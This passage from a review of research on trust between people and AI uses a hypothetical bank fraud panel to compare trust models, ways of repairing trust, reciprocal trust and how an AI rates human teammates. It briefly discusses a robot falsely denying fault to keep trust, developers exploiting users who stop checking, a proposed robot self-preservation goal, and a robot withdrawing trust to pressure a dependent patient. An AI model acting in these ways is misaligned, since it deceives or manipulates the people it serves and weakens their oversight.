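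When Guo and Yang did so, the failure weight was generally larger. In a bigger experiment, reported in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people do a similar task with a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. The failure weight was again larger on average (2.57, against 1.64 for a success). But the 91 people in the largest group, whose ratings fit the model closely, gave slightly more weight to successes (2.21 against 1.88). The average failure weight was higher because of 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout and who had a failure weight of 6.48 and a success weight of 0.43. The other 14 people were "oscillators", whose ratings swung too much for the model to fit.

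The starting totals also affect how much trust changes after each outcome. The largest group's totals averaged 232 and 128, so someone with those averages would begin at 0.64 and lose only about 0.003 after one failure. Starting Ruth at 2 and 2 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it also makes her trust change far more easily than that of most of these people.

Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% in the largest group. They were not significantly better at detecting threats, and they scored lower on the steering task, which they kept leaving to check the photographs. Chung and Yang also tried to predict people's types from personality and expectations, and were right 70% of the time. Guessing the largest group every time would do about as well, since it contained 91 of the 130 participants, which is also 70%.

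*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues for the claim that failures move trust about 1.5 times as much as successes. The paper says the meta-analysis covers 69 studies in one place and 142 in another, so the ratio needs checking against the original. In Kalluri's simulation, a failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, but total losses stayed below total gains because successes were frequent and trust could recover between failures. Simulated trust was highest in a robot that failed two tasks in three. Kalluri takes this as a sign that trust can diverge from performance, though it may equally result from odd rules for how the simulated people behave.

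All of this evidence concerns robots or simple detectors. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) covers something closer to a modern assistant. Its 240 participants used one AI ten times each for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control how often they were right. After seeing whether each answer was correct, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have under a version of the Beta model with equal weights.

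Suppose Ruth's experience gives a = 8 and b = 2, so her trust is 0.80. One failure should lower it to 8/11, or 0.73. If she updates at half speed, it falls only to about 0.76.

Hardly anyone updates their estimate at a steady half speed, though. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates had not changed at all. Those that did change moved, on average, almost exactly as far as the model predicts. An unchanged estimate can mean that Ruth learned nothing, or that she learned too little to bother moving the slider. People whose estimates never changed ended an average of 30 points from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 for the others, so some of them kept estimates that were wrong.

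The reanalysis offers suggestive evidence at best about how failures affect trust. Among people whose trust changed, the most common pattern was a different response to successes and failures. But in simulations of people who followed that pattern exactly, the method recognised it only 40% of the time. The triple weight in Ruth's example is therefore a possibility to test for each reviewer, and a bank that assumed it for everyone would be wrong about many of them.

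### Trust as a hidden state

The Beta model estimates trust from the AI's actions. Other models treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from the person's actions.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of trust based on an online experiment set in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, people either let a robot deliver medicines by itself or drove it by remote control, and then did a counting task. The robot succeeded on 75% of its solo deliveries. The model treats each person's trust as either high or low. It estimates how likely someone at each level is to let the robot go alone, and how likely each event is to move them to the other level.

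Suppose the model starts with a 50% probability that a participant's trust is high, and she sends the robot on a simple delivery. People with high trust always did this, and people with low trust did it 51% of the time. The probability that her trust is high therefore rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.51), or 66%. If the robot succeeds, high trust stays high and low trust has a 21% chance of becoming high, which brings the probability to 73%. If the robot fails and then apologises and promises to do better, the probability drops to 46%.

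The model's estimates rose and fell with the trust ratings that participants gave after each round. That is encouraging, but the data came from only 16 people, and the researchers fitted the model to those same people without testing it on anyone new.

A different problem is that, on delivery points alone, the people whom the model labels as highly trusting were making the worse choice. A solo delivery earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, which averages 12.5 points at 75% reliability. Driving the robot always earned 30, though these people may have been glad to avoid the driving.

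A hidden-state model would give the bank a faster estimate of Ruth's trust, because it can use her response to the AI's answer the same day, while the Beta model has to wait for the investigation. But if Ruth stops following the AI for a reason unrelated to trust, such as slow-loading reports, the hidden-state model will count that as a loss of trust. An AI that plans its actions around such an estimate, as some do, would then try to restore her trust instead of addressing the actual cause.

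### Trusting or checking

The models so far assume that the AI performs the same way however closely people watch it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, March 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, users who trust an AI check it less, and developers can take advantage of this.

In one model, users and developers interact over repeated rounds. A developer either pays extra to make a safe system or releases an unsafe one and risks a penalty. Some users always adopt the system without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using the system if they find it unsafe. Some check every round until they have seen a run of safe results, then check only occasionally. Others give up on the system after a run of unsafe results and check only occasionally whether things have improved. People copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

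In the paper's model, a safe system gives a user 4 points a round for ten rounds. If each check takes away 0.5 points, a user who always checks averages 3.5 points a round. One who checks in each of the first three rounds and then a quarter of the time averages about 3.76, and one who never checks gets all 4. So as long as developers keep their systems safe, each user does best by not checking.

A safe developer earns 3.5 points a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from each user who never checks, but only 0.39 from each user who checks, because those users leave after one round. If everyone starts out using the system, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users never check. A fairly small minority of users who check is therefore enough to protect everyone, though each of them would be better off leaving the checking to others.

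In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When this cost was low, developers kept building safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled, with users relaxing, developers cutting corners and users becoming vigilant again. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers switched to building unsafe systems, and users then abandoned the technology. Safe development survived higher costs in a second set of simulations, where users learned by trial and error and so kept trying different strategies. The equations allow three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The safe outcome is stable when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of making it safe.

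Bashir and colleagues tested the model only with mathematics and simulation, so their results show what follows from its assumptions but provide little evidence of how real users behave. For instance, a check in the model always reveals the truth, whereas Ruth can read a report carefully and still miss the AI's mistake. Her vendor also has many customers, so it won't change its product in response to one reviewer becoming less careful. The risk of people leaving the checking to someone else does apply to the panel. If Ruth and Omar each assume that the other reads the AI's reasons, neither will check them, even though the bank pays for two reviewers. Faster reports would make this less likely.

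### Trust before any experience

Ruth has some level of trust in the AI before it answers any questions. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) describes the sources of this early trust in teams that have to start work immediately. People bring information such as stereotypes, certificates and what they know of the supplier. They also respond to surface cues and to the setting, and some people are more trusting than others.

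Trust in robot teammates can be fragile. In one experiment, 22 people, most of whom had never worked with a robot, searched a mock fire scene for gas leaks with two wheeled robots. For half of them, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. Afterwards, this half trusted the robots less than the others did, even though communication had returned before the end. Human operators secretly drove the robots, so the experiment tests reactions to silence and has little to do with how good the robots were.

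In the Beta model, initial trust has a strength as well as a level. If Ruth starts at a = 20 and b = 20 instead of 2 and 2, her trust is still 0.50. But the same eight successes and two failures, each counting once, now take her only to 28/50, or 0.56, instead of 0.71. A questionnaire on the first day would give the bank the same score for both versions of Ruth. (The strength of the starting point matters again when a panel sets voting weights from a short track record.)

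Experience with an AI on one task also affects how much people trust it at the start of the next. In the experiment with the multipurpose assistant, Biswas and colleagues found that people who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. If Ruth ends a month of card payments rating the AI at 90 instead of 70, she would be expected to rate it 6 to 8 points higher when she starts on invoices. The AI's skill with cards is poor evidence of its skill with invoices, so the bank should tell her how well it has done on invoices before she begins.

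### How trust spreads

Omar's opinion of the AI can change Ruth's even when she has seen nothing new herself. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the Beta model to cover this. When Omar tells Ruth how much he trusts the AI, a figure higher than hers adds to her a, and a lower one adds to her b. The amount added is the gap between the two figures, multiplied by her trust in Omar and by a number for how much hearsay affects her.

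Suppose Ruth has a = 10 and b = 4, so her trust in the AI is 10/14, or 0.71, and Omar reports that his is 0.31. The gap is 0.40. If she trusts Omar at 0.8 and her hearsay number is 5, the model adds 0.40 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6 to b. Her trust in the AI falls to 10/15.6, or 0.64, even though the AI hasn't made a mistake.

Fifteen pairs of people tested the model in a simulated threat search with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each session, each person worked with one drone and told their partner how much they trusted it. The model fitted people's ratings with an error of 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 without the hearsay terms. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the fuller model has two more parameters to adjust to the same ratings. The researchers did not test it on new people. The experiment also required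 everyone to share a score after every session, and the model assumes that they did so honestly. In everyday work, people may instead complain about the AI on a bad day and say nothing on a good one.

Distrust can also spread from one AI to another. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found a similar effect on moral judgments. In an experiment with 720 people, participants who saw a chatbot or a human assistant behave immorally thought worse of the whole group it belonged to. A second experiment suggested that people judge AIs more harshly than humans in this respect. Neither experiment on moral judgments shows what happens to reliance, but if the bank's customer-service chatbot makes an embarrassing mistake, Ruth may trust the fraud AI less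 too.

### Repairing trust after an error

Most experiments on repairing trust use robots. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the construction study that tracked trust at several points, measured average trust in a robot delivering materials at 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. The robot then apologised and showed a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. On a second task, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

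Mangalindan and colleagues compared four kinds of message. After every failed solo delivery, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it was at fault. The hidden-state model gave these estimates of what happened next:

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
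| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

The long explanations also told people what staff were doing about the problem, which may be why only they had much effect on people whose trust was already low. Even if all 16 people had always sent the robot alone, each message would have followed only about 60 failures on average, so these estimates are rough and the gap between 83% and 74% could easily be due to chance. The study also had no silent robot for comparison.

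Denial does well in the table, but it is a bad policy for an AI that was wrong. Successful denial keeps trust high after evidence that it should fall, which is likely to cause overtrust. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using it to deceive. Denial may also fail in other settings. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes experiments in which apologies that accepted blame did better than denial, and denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025), however, cites a navigation study in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation. On the panel, the investigation would eventually expose a false excuse.

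*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that breaking a promise reduces trust more than failing after a simpler repair. Kalluri reports that Esterwood and Robert found that, after three violations, none of the usual messages fully restored how trustworthy people thought a robot was. An AI that promises Ruth it will never miss another forged invoice therefore risks losing more of her trust if it does miss one than if it had offered a simpler repair.

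Better performance seems to raise trust more than any message does. In the delivery experiment, one success had a 21% chance of turning low trust into high, about twice the chance for a long explanation. But people with low trust often drove the robot themselves, so it couldn't earn their trust by succeeding. Ruth's panel avoids this problem as long as she sees how the AI's answers turned out, including those she rejected. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to repair a mistake, even clumsily, than when it did nothing. The paper also counts an explanation combined with an apology among the best verbal repairs.

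It is unclear how well these results apply to systems that mostly produce text. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, point out that many robot studies use tightly scripted scenes, often shown as online videos, where the viewer has nothing at stake. Early research on language models covers some of the same questions. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. People broadly preferred the explanatory ones, but disagreed about which apology suited a hallucination, where the chatbot had made something up. Some found the messages too long, and the study had no version without an apology. It also measured only which apology people liked, so the bank cannot learn from it whether an explanation would make Ruth more willing to follow the AI's next correct answer.

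## Should trust run both ways?

Ruth and Omar have to work out how far to trust the AI. Their own answers also vary in quality, so it might seem sensible for the AI to assess them too. Researchers call trust that runs both ways reciprocal trust, but the term can mean three different things. The AI may keep an estimate of how trustworthy each person is for a task. It may show people that estimate, in words or by how far it defers to them. Or the person and the AI may owe each other something, as colleagues do.

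A panel can have any of these without the others. The bank could store an estimate of Omar's accuracy that no reviewer sees. A chatbot can tell Ruth that it trusts her judgment without estimating her accuracy. Ruth and Omar owe each other honesty whether or not anyone has counted their mistakes. So a good argument for keeping an estimate doesn't settle whether to display it, or whether anyone owes the AI anything.

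### Keeping an estimate of each person

In *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (2024), Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues argue that trust should be calibrated in both directions, so that the AI's trust in a person also matches that person's trustworthiness. They define trust as one party's belief about how trustworthy another is for a given task in a given team. A program can hold such a belief without having feelings about the person.

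Their example is a car in which a person drives on an AI's instructions and the AI takes over when it detects danger. To know when to take over, the AI has to estimate how safely the person will drive. It leaves a struggling driver at the wheel if its estimate is too high, and takes control from someone who was coping if its estimate is too low. The AI also has to predict whether the driver will follow its instructions, which depends partly on how much the driver trusts it. So it may need to estimate the driver's trust as well as skill.

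Suppose the panel's AI can ask one reviewer to take a second look at a doubtful payment. Omar is right on 90% of invoices and 65% of card payments, while Ruth is right on 75% of invoices and 85% of card payments. If half the doubtful payments are invoices and half are card payments, picking a reviewer at random makes the second look right 78.75% of the time. Sending invoices to Omar and card payments to Ruth raises that to 87.5%. This gain doesn't require that anyone see the accuracy estimates or that the AI have any obligations to the reviewers.

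This depends on the estimates being right. Centeio Jorge and colleagues knew of no method that had worked in tests with real people for inferring someone's trustworthiness from their behaviour. The bank's problem is easier because its investigations eventually show who was right.

### Matching trust or returning it

In *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, Zonca and Sciutti (2021) argue instead that reciprocal trust may support work with robots, much as it does among people, where someone who never trusts others can't expect much trust back. In one experiment they cite, a robot that showed vulnerability made the people in its group more willing to show theirs. In another, people were more willing to trust a robot that blamed itself when joint work failed. But a robot can admit a weakness without trusting anyone, so these results support the argument only indirectly. The paper also describes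 a robot, developed by Vinanzi and colleagues, that monitored its human partner and took over when necessary, which improved their joint performance. This result supports the Delft position that a robot should keep an estimate of its partner.

Zonca and Sciutti think that when a robot assists people who need its support, such as patients with reduced mobility, it could help for the robot to withdraw its trust from those who don't trust it. The robot's distrust would signal that the patient had broken a social norm, and the patient might then trust it more. They worry more about the opposite case, in which a robot responds to a patient's trust by allowing the patient more autonomy than is safe.

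If an AI trusts people as much as they trust it, its trust may not match how trustworthy they are. In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar switched to the AI's answer equally often, so such an AI would trust them equally, although Omar was much better at spotting its mistakes. If the AI began to miss forged invoices and Omar rightly stopped following it, the AI would lower its trust in him when the panel most needed his judgment. The AI can use Omar's trust to predict whether he will take its advice, but it should not treat that trust as a sign of whether his own answers are right.

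### Is it trust if only one side trusts?

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust doesn't require the trustee to trust back. Schäfer, Esterbauer and Kubicek (2024) build on this in *Trusting robots*, where they define trust in robots as an asymmetric relation, described from the human trustor's side. They argue that this definition suits every type of robot. On this view, Ruth can trust the AI whether or not it can trust anyone.

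Wacquez and colleagues object that sociologists would not call this trust. They list four conditions that make trust between people possible:

- Both parties commit themselves, and the commitment changes what each may do.
- The trustee could betray the trustor, which is worse than disappointing them. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, they say that betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm.
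- The trustor submits to the trustee's judgment.
- Each can make claims on the other. The trustee must not exploit the trustor, and the trustor must refrain from constant checking.

They conclude that robots meet none of these conditions. A robot can malfunction, but it can't betray anyone in this sense, and it would be odd to tell one, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!" A sociologist could therefore say that robotics researchers are studying reliance and calling it trust. (Reliance here means an attitude of depending on something while remaining its judge, not observable behaviour.)

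The objection is strong against the claim that Ruth and the AI owe each other something, but much weaker against keeping an estimate, because the estimate is just as useful under any name. The 87.5% figure would not change if the bank renamed its trust scores "accuracy records", which might be a better name.

The sociological standard would also be a poor goal for the panel. Wacquez and colleagues draw on the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who holds that if I trust someone, there can't be particular respects in which I distrust them. That rules out trusting Omar on invoices but not on card payments, which is the distinction calibrated trust requires. Meeting the betrayal condition would be even stranger, because the bank would need an AI with its own interests and a reason to harm Ruth. Zonca and Sciutti discuss a proposal by Man and Damasio that would partly meet this condition by giving robots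 a goal of self-preservation, tempered by empathy, so that they can act as peers. A fraud panel would probably gain little from that.

Ruth can still make claims on somebody. Wacquez and colleagues point out that people may or may not trust the institutions that design, build and deploy robots. If the vendor secretly tilts the AI to earn more fees, the vendor has betrayed the panel in the full sense. If the bank uses the AI's estimates to discipline staff after promising not to, Omar has a complaint against the bank. The obligations in a human–AI team are real, but for now they seem to hold between the people and organisations around the AI.

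As a middle ground, Wacquez and colleagues suggest treating trust more broadly, as a practical and often unreflective way of dealing with a situation. People can feel that a robot has violated their expectations even though it intended nothing, and researchers can study that reaction without deciding whether a machine can betray anyone.

### Humans as handlers

Another approach is to accept that the relationship is unequal and try to use the inequality well. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque, autonomous AI see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A handler can't see why a dog does what it does, but learns when it is likely to misbehave. The handler decides when to let the dog off the leash and is responsible for the result.

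Wood thinks familiarity matters more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. Future handlers should therefore be present during the AI's training, see its mistakes and try to trick it. They should also help with troubleshooting after it has been in use. On the panel, Ruth might spend a week before launch feeding the AI forged invoices to learn which kinds it misses.

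Wood says that dogs and handlers learn to trust each other by training together, and that human–machine teams should likewise involve handlers throughout training. The handler's trust carries over to AI more easily than the dog's. A trained dog may ignore a stranger, but the fraud AI will give the same answer to anyone who logs in, unless the bank has built it to keep estimates of its users. Wood also doubts that an AI could be sincere, and notes that handlers may see programmed signs of sincerity as just programming.

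The paper discusses other limits of the analogy. Networked AI systems can all repeat the same error, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines that are supposed to be expendable. In one report Wood cites, a soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

The paper is a philosophical argument, mostly about the military, and it calls for empirical research on real teams. Familiarity alone may not show Ruth how much to trust the AI. Some people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues never changed their estimates of the AI, however its answers turned out. A vendor can also update a model overnight, and Ruth's feel for it may then be out of date.

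The handler model is most useful for how it treats responsibility, but it doesn't fit a voting panel well. A handler can hold a dog back, but the AI's vote counts even when Ruth disagrees with it. If the bank wants Ruth to answer for the AI's votes, it has to give her some power to stop them.

### When a robot appears to trust people

In *If you trust me, I will trust you*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) tested what happens when a machine shows trust in a person. Fifty people judged the distance between two brief flashes on a screen by touching a point the same distance beyond the second flash. Half believed their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot, and half believed it was a computer, but the same algorithm produced the partner's answers for both groups. The robot group met iCub beforehand. It greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze and reached towards a tablet as if about to play,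 but it was out of sight during the task.

In the first joint task, participants made an estimate, saw their partner's and then chose a final answer anywhere between the two. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the partner's estimate, which is also called the weight of advice. It averaged 0.35 for the robot and 0.26 for the computer. The partner was clearly more accurate than the participants, but nobody told them who was right, and on average they rated themselves as the better judges.

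In the next task, the person and the partner took turns making the final decision, which let participants see how much the partner deferred to them. In one block of trials, the partner moved 64% of the way to the person's answer on average, and in another only 18%. If Ruth had said 10 cm and the partner 12 cm, the partner's final answer would have been about 10.7 cm in the deferential block and 11.6 cm in the stubborn one. Every participant completed both blocks, in varying order.

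The table shows how people changed from the first joint task. Error is given as a share of the true distance, and it was about 0.20 for both groups when they worked alone.

| Partner | Change in error of people's own estimates | Change in movement towards the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential computer | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Stubborn computer | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Deferential robot | +0.02 | No significant change |
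| Stubborn robot | No significant change | No significant change |

People who thought they were working with a computer became a little more accurate, whether or not it deferred to them. People working with the robot did not improve, and they became slightly less accurate when it deferred to them. The decline was larger among those who more sharply lowered their rating of the robot's accuracy relative to their rating of their own. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people took the robot's trust in them as a sign that it was incompetent and stopped learning from it, even though its estimates were as good as before.

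Although people seemed to have lost confidence in the deferential robot, they still moved their final answers towards the robot's as much as they had in the first joint task. Perhaps they didn't want to show their doubts to a robot that had been so considerate. To test whether people were protecting a continuing relationship, the researchers added a last block, in which participants knew that the experiment was about to end. Movement towards the robot fell by a statistically significant 0.034, while movement towards the computer fell by 0.016, which was not significant.

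In Zonca and Sciutti's summary, people were unwilling to disclose their distrust if they expected to interact with the robot again. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two drops was not significant, so the experiment can't show that the robot group behaved differently from the computer group. The partner also behaved in the last block as it had most recently, so some people in the robot group finished with a stubborn robot, which had shown them no consideration to repay.

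Participants also did not return the robot's trust in the ordinary sense. They moved no further towards a deferential robot or computer than towards a stubborn one, whereas people in a similar experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues moved further towards a supposed human partner who had deferred to them.

The panel also can't learn from this experiment how people would react to deference they had earned. The partner was more accurate than they were, so it should have leaned towards its own answers. Moving 0.64 of the way to theirs gave them more credit than they deserved, and the partner followed this script regardless of how well each person was doing. The task was also a simple judgment of distance, and Zonca and colleagues warn against applying the results to decisions about social issues.

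### Displaying the AI's trust

When an AI defers to Ruth, she can't tell whether it rates her ability highly or its own ability poorly. The robot experiment suggests that people may assume the second. If the panel's AI changes its answer after seeing hers, its report should give the two reasons separately. It could state that Ruth was right on 45 of the last 50 invoices of this type, and that the AI is often wrong when the supplier's details are missing. Nobody in the experiment saw an explanation like this, so the bank would have to test whether it helps.

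An AI that shows too little trust in people may also cause problems. Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-Machine Trust in Emerging Human-Machine Relationships*, argue that feeling trusted connects the two directions of trust. In their account, people who don't feel trusted by an AI question its reliability and its willingness to cooperate, and so depend on it less. They base this largely on human teams, and acknowledge that little research has examined how people perceive an AI's trust in them. If they are right, a blunt score of 58% beside Omar's name could make him use the AI less, even when its advice is good.

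It would be safer to show Omar his record on each type of payment, including the cases he got wrong, and leave out any overall verdict on him. Inflating his score would be a mistake because it would give him a false idea of his accuracy and, if he reacted like the people in the robot group, might also lower his opinion of the AI.

People also respond well to information they can act on. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, describe a factory worker who was helping to train an AI assistant. When the researchers explained that phrases such as "right now" helped the system connect his speech to his actions, he asked for a list of such phrases so he could use them on purpose.

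That was helpful because the worker and the developers wanted the same thing. But if the AI's estimate of Omar affects how much his vote counts, he has a reason to do whatever raises it. If the estimate goes up when he answers quickly, and he knows this, he can raise it by reading less. An estimate based on correct answers is harder to manipulate, since the main way to raise it is to be right more often.

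### When an AI distrusts people

Some objections to machine distrust concern autonomy. Xie and Zhou give the example of car safety systems that override the driver, which can prevent accidents but also take a decision away from the person. They hold that people should keep ultimate authority, including control of the off switch. The assistive robot that withdraws trust to win a patient's compliance raises a different concern, because it pressures someone who depends on it. A patient may have good reasons to refuse its help, such as pain the robot can't detect. Watkins and colleagues suggest asking questions as a milder response to doubt. If someone asks a chatbot about exciting uses for fertilizer, it can ask whether they are planning a garden before it refuses to answer. On the panel, the AI could ask Omar why he approved an odd payment before it lowers its trust in him.

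An estimate of people's accuracy can also exclude them unfairly, even when every record behind it is correct. Suppose Ruth is right on 90% of easy payments and 70% of hard ones, and Omar on 85% and 65%. Ruth is better at both, but if 80% of her payments are hard and only 20% of his are, her overall accuracy is 74% and his is 81%. An AI that ignored difficulty would trust Omar more.

Bad luck can have a lasting effect too. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer of the first ten payments right. If the AI then stops sending that reviewer work, they have no way to correct its estimate of their accuracy. The bank can limit this by giving every reviewer a minimum share of each type of payment and waiting for more results before it acts on a low estimate.

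Some AI systems may also judge people by who they are. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) describes a test that gave five language models scenarios about people who varied in gender, religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) and age (20, 40 or 60), and asked the models for trust scores. The bank could run a similar check by giving its AI the same work record several times, changing only the reviewer's age or religion. Any consistent difference in the scores would be a reason not to use them. Keeping such details from the AI would be simpler, though names and working patterns may still reveal some of them.

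The AI needs data about people to estimate anything, which raises the problem of surveillance. A record of Omar's answers is fairly ordinary for an employer to keep, but some researchers want to go much further and read people's trust from their faces and bodies. Wacquez and colleagues report that one system distinguished trust from mistrust by facial features with 84% accuracy, while heart-rate measures reached 68% and skin conductance 69%. They see people's difficulty in controlling their physiology as an advantage, since it may reveal feelings that someone is trying to hide.

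For Omar, that is a good reason to object. He may want to keep a low opinion of the AI to himself, particularly if his manager bought it. The readings would also often be wrong. Suppose he distrusts the AI on 10 of 100 shifts, and a face-reading system is right 84% of the time, both on those shifts and on the rest. It would flag about 23 shifts, only about 8 of them correctly. Even a perfect reading would show only how Omar feels about the AI, which is poor evidence of whether he can spot a forged invoice.

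Close monitoring is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the two sides owe each other something. On the sociological account, people who trust someone are supposed to watch them less closely. The more data the AI gathers on Ruth to trust her accurately, the less its treatment of her resembles trust between colleagues. The bank can still justify keeping a modest record of her answers, because it needs to know how good they are, but it should not present this to her as a sign of respect.

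Watkins and colleagues suggest letting people see and edit the data an AI stores about them. Letting people see it is clearly a good idea, but if the record affects voting weights, reviewers could edit it to improve their own scores. The bank could instead let Omar challenge an entry, such as someone else's mistake logged under his name, and have someone outside the panel decide whether to correct it.

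## How an AI estimates whether a person can be relied on

Letting Omar correct his record won't help much if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the record correctly shows that he turned down three requests for a second look yesterday. He may not have known enough about those payments, he may have been busy, or he may dislike second looks. The bank would respond differently in each case, so an AI that only lowers a general reliability score leaves out the reason, which the bank needs to know.

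### Competence and willingness

*Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) divides an AI's belief about one person and one task into competence and willingness, using a scheme that Falcone and Castelfranchi developed for software agents. Competence is whether the person has the abilities the task requires. Willingness is whether they will do the task in the circumstances, regardless of their abilities. The scheme also includes dependence, which is how much the trustor, here the AI, needs this person for the task.

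Omar is right on 90% of his second looks at invoices, and Ruth on 75% of hers. Suppose Omar accepts only 60% of the requests, because they arrive while he is finishing his own work, and Ruth accepts 95%. If they accept easy and hard invoices alike, a request to Omar has a 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% chance of producing a correct second look, and a request to Ruth has a 0.95 × 0.75 = 71% chance. An AI that considered only accuracy would keep asking Omar. If it combined accuracy and acceptance rate into one score, it would ask Ruth, but it couldn't tell the bank that asking Omar at a better time of day might solve the problem.

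### Hidden traits and visible cues

An AI can't observe a person's competence or willingness directly. Researchers call a person's hidden characteristics krypta, and the observable behaviour that gives clues to them manifesta. For example, Omar's punctuality (manifesta) is a clue to his commitment (krypta).

*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) collects possible cues for each of the three grounds for trusting people in Mayer and colleagues' model. The last column applies these cues to the panel.

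| Hidden trait | Cues from research on teams | Possible cue on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Success, speed, thorough work, suitable use of tools | Omar judges most invoices correctly |
| Benevolence | Helping a teammate with a task or completing it for them | Omar takes some of Ruth's payments when she is behind |
| Integrity | Credible communication, fairness, keeping one's word | Omar admits that he hasn't read a file |

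The same cue can point to different traits. Some researchers count availability and commitment as signs of integrity, while others link them to benevolence. A quick answer could show skill or carelessness. Benevolence takes time to develop, so an AI that started working with a person this morning has little evidence for judging it.

The traits matter more for some tasks than for others. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a dissertation defended in Delft that April, shows how to write trust as a weighted sum:

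trust = w₁ × ability + w₂ × benevolence + w₃ × integrity

The weights depend on the task and the situation. Suppose the AI rates Omar at 0.9 for ability, 0.5 for benevolence and 0.8 for integrity. For spotting forged invoices, the bank might choose weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give him an overall score of 0.85. For reporting his own mistakes, weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.76. Someone has to choose these weights, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two reviewers.

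### The supermarket experiment

The 2024 paper tested its cues in an online game. Fifty-four people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, each spent ten minutes as a worker in a small supermarket drawn on a grid. Two artificial agents, X and Z, kept asking for products. The worker chose an agent to help, found the product, carried it back and pressed "Collected". Workers could also press the button without bringing the right product, which counted as a lie, or press "Give up". The agents followed a simple script, so the experiment tested cues that an AI might use without having an AI use them.

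A successful delivery added 10 points to both the worker's personal score and the team's score. A lie also added 10 points to the worker's score but subtracted 5 from the team's, and giving up subtracted 5 from both.

The researchers used four groups to make people's behaviour more varied. One group played the basic game. Another could see every product from anywhere in the shop, which made the search easier. A third imagined that X was a friend, and X shared their avatar's colour and spoke in a friendlier way. The fourth imagined having a temporary job that paid by personal score, which gave them a reason to lie.

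The game logged what each person did. For ability, the researchers calculated the time and moves each successful delivery took, adjusting the moves for the distance to the product. For benevolence towards X, they used the share of a person's successful deliveries that went to X. For integrity, they counted lies and abandoned tasks and checked whether the person treated X and Z the same. They compared these cues with people's ratings of their own ability, benevolence and integrity, and with two measures of success: how many deliveries each person made to X, and what share of X's requests the person fulfilled.

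The Bayesian analysis estimated the probability that each difference or correlation was above zero, instead of classifying it as significant or not. People who imagined X as a friend rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 in the basic game, and there was a 90% probability that the friend group's true average was higher. The two groups' behaviour differed less. In both, about 60% of successful deliveries went to X, and the probability that the friend group truly favoured X more was only 77%.

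People who rated themselves as more trustworthy overall tended to fulfil more of X's requests, with a correlation of 0.5. The cues for individual traits matched the self-ratings less well, with a correlation of 0.3 for benevolence and no stronger than 0.2 for any cue to ability or integrity. Some of the strongest results in the paper are almost true by definition. For example, people who needed less time for each delivery made more deliveries in ten minutes. The study barely tested the integrity cues, because almost nobody lied or gave up. Participants were on a call with the experimenter, which may have encouraged honesty.

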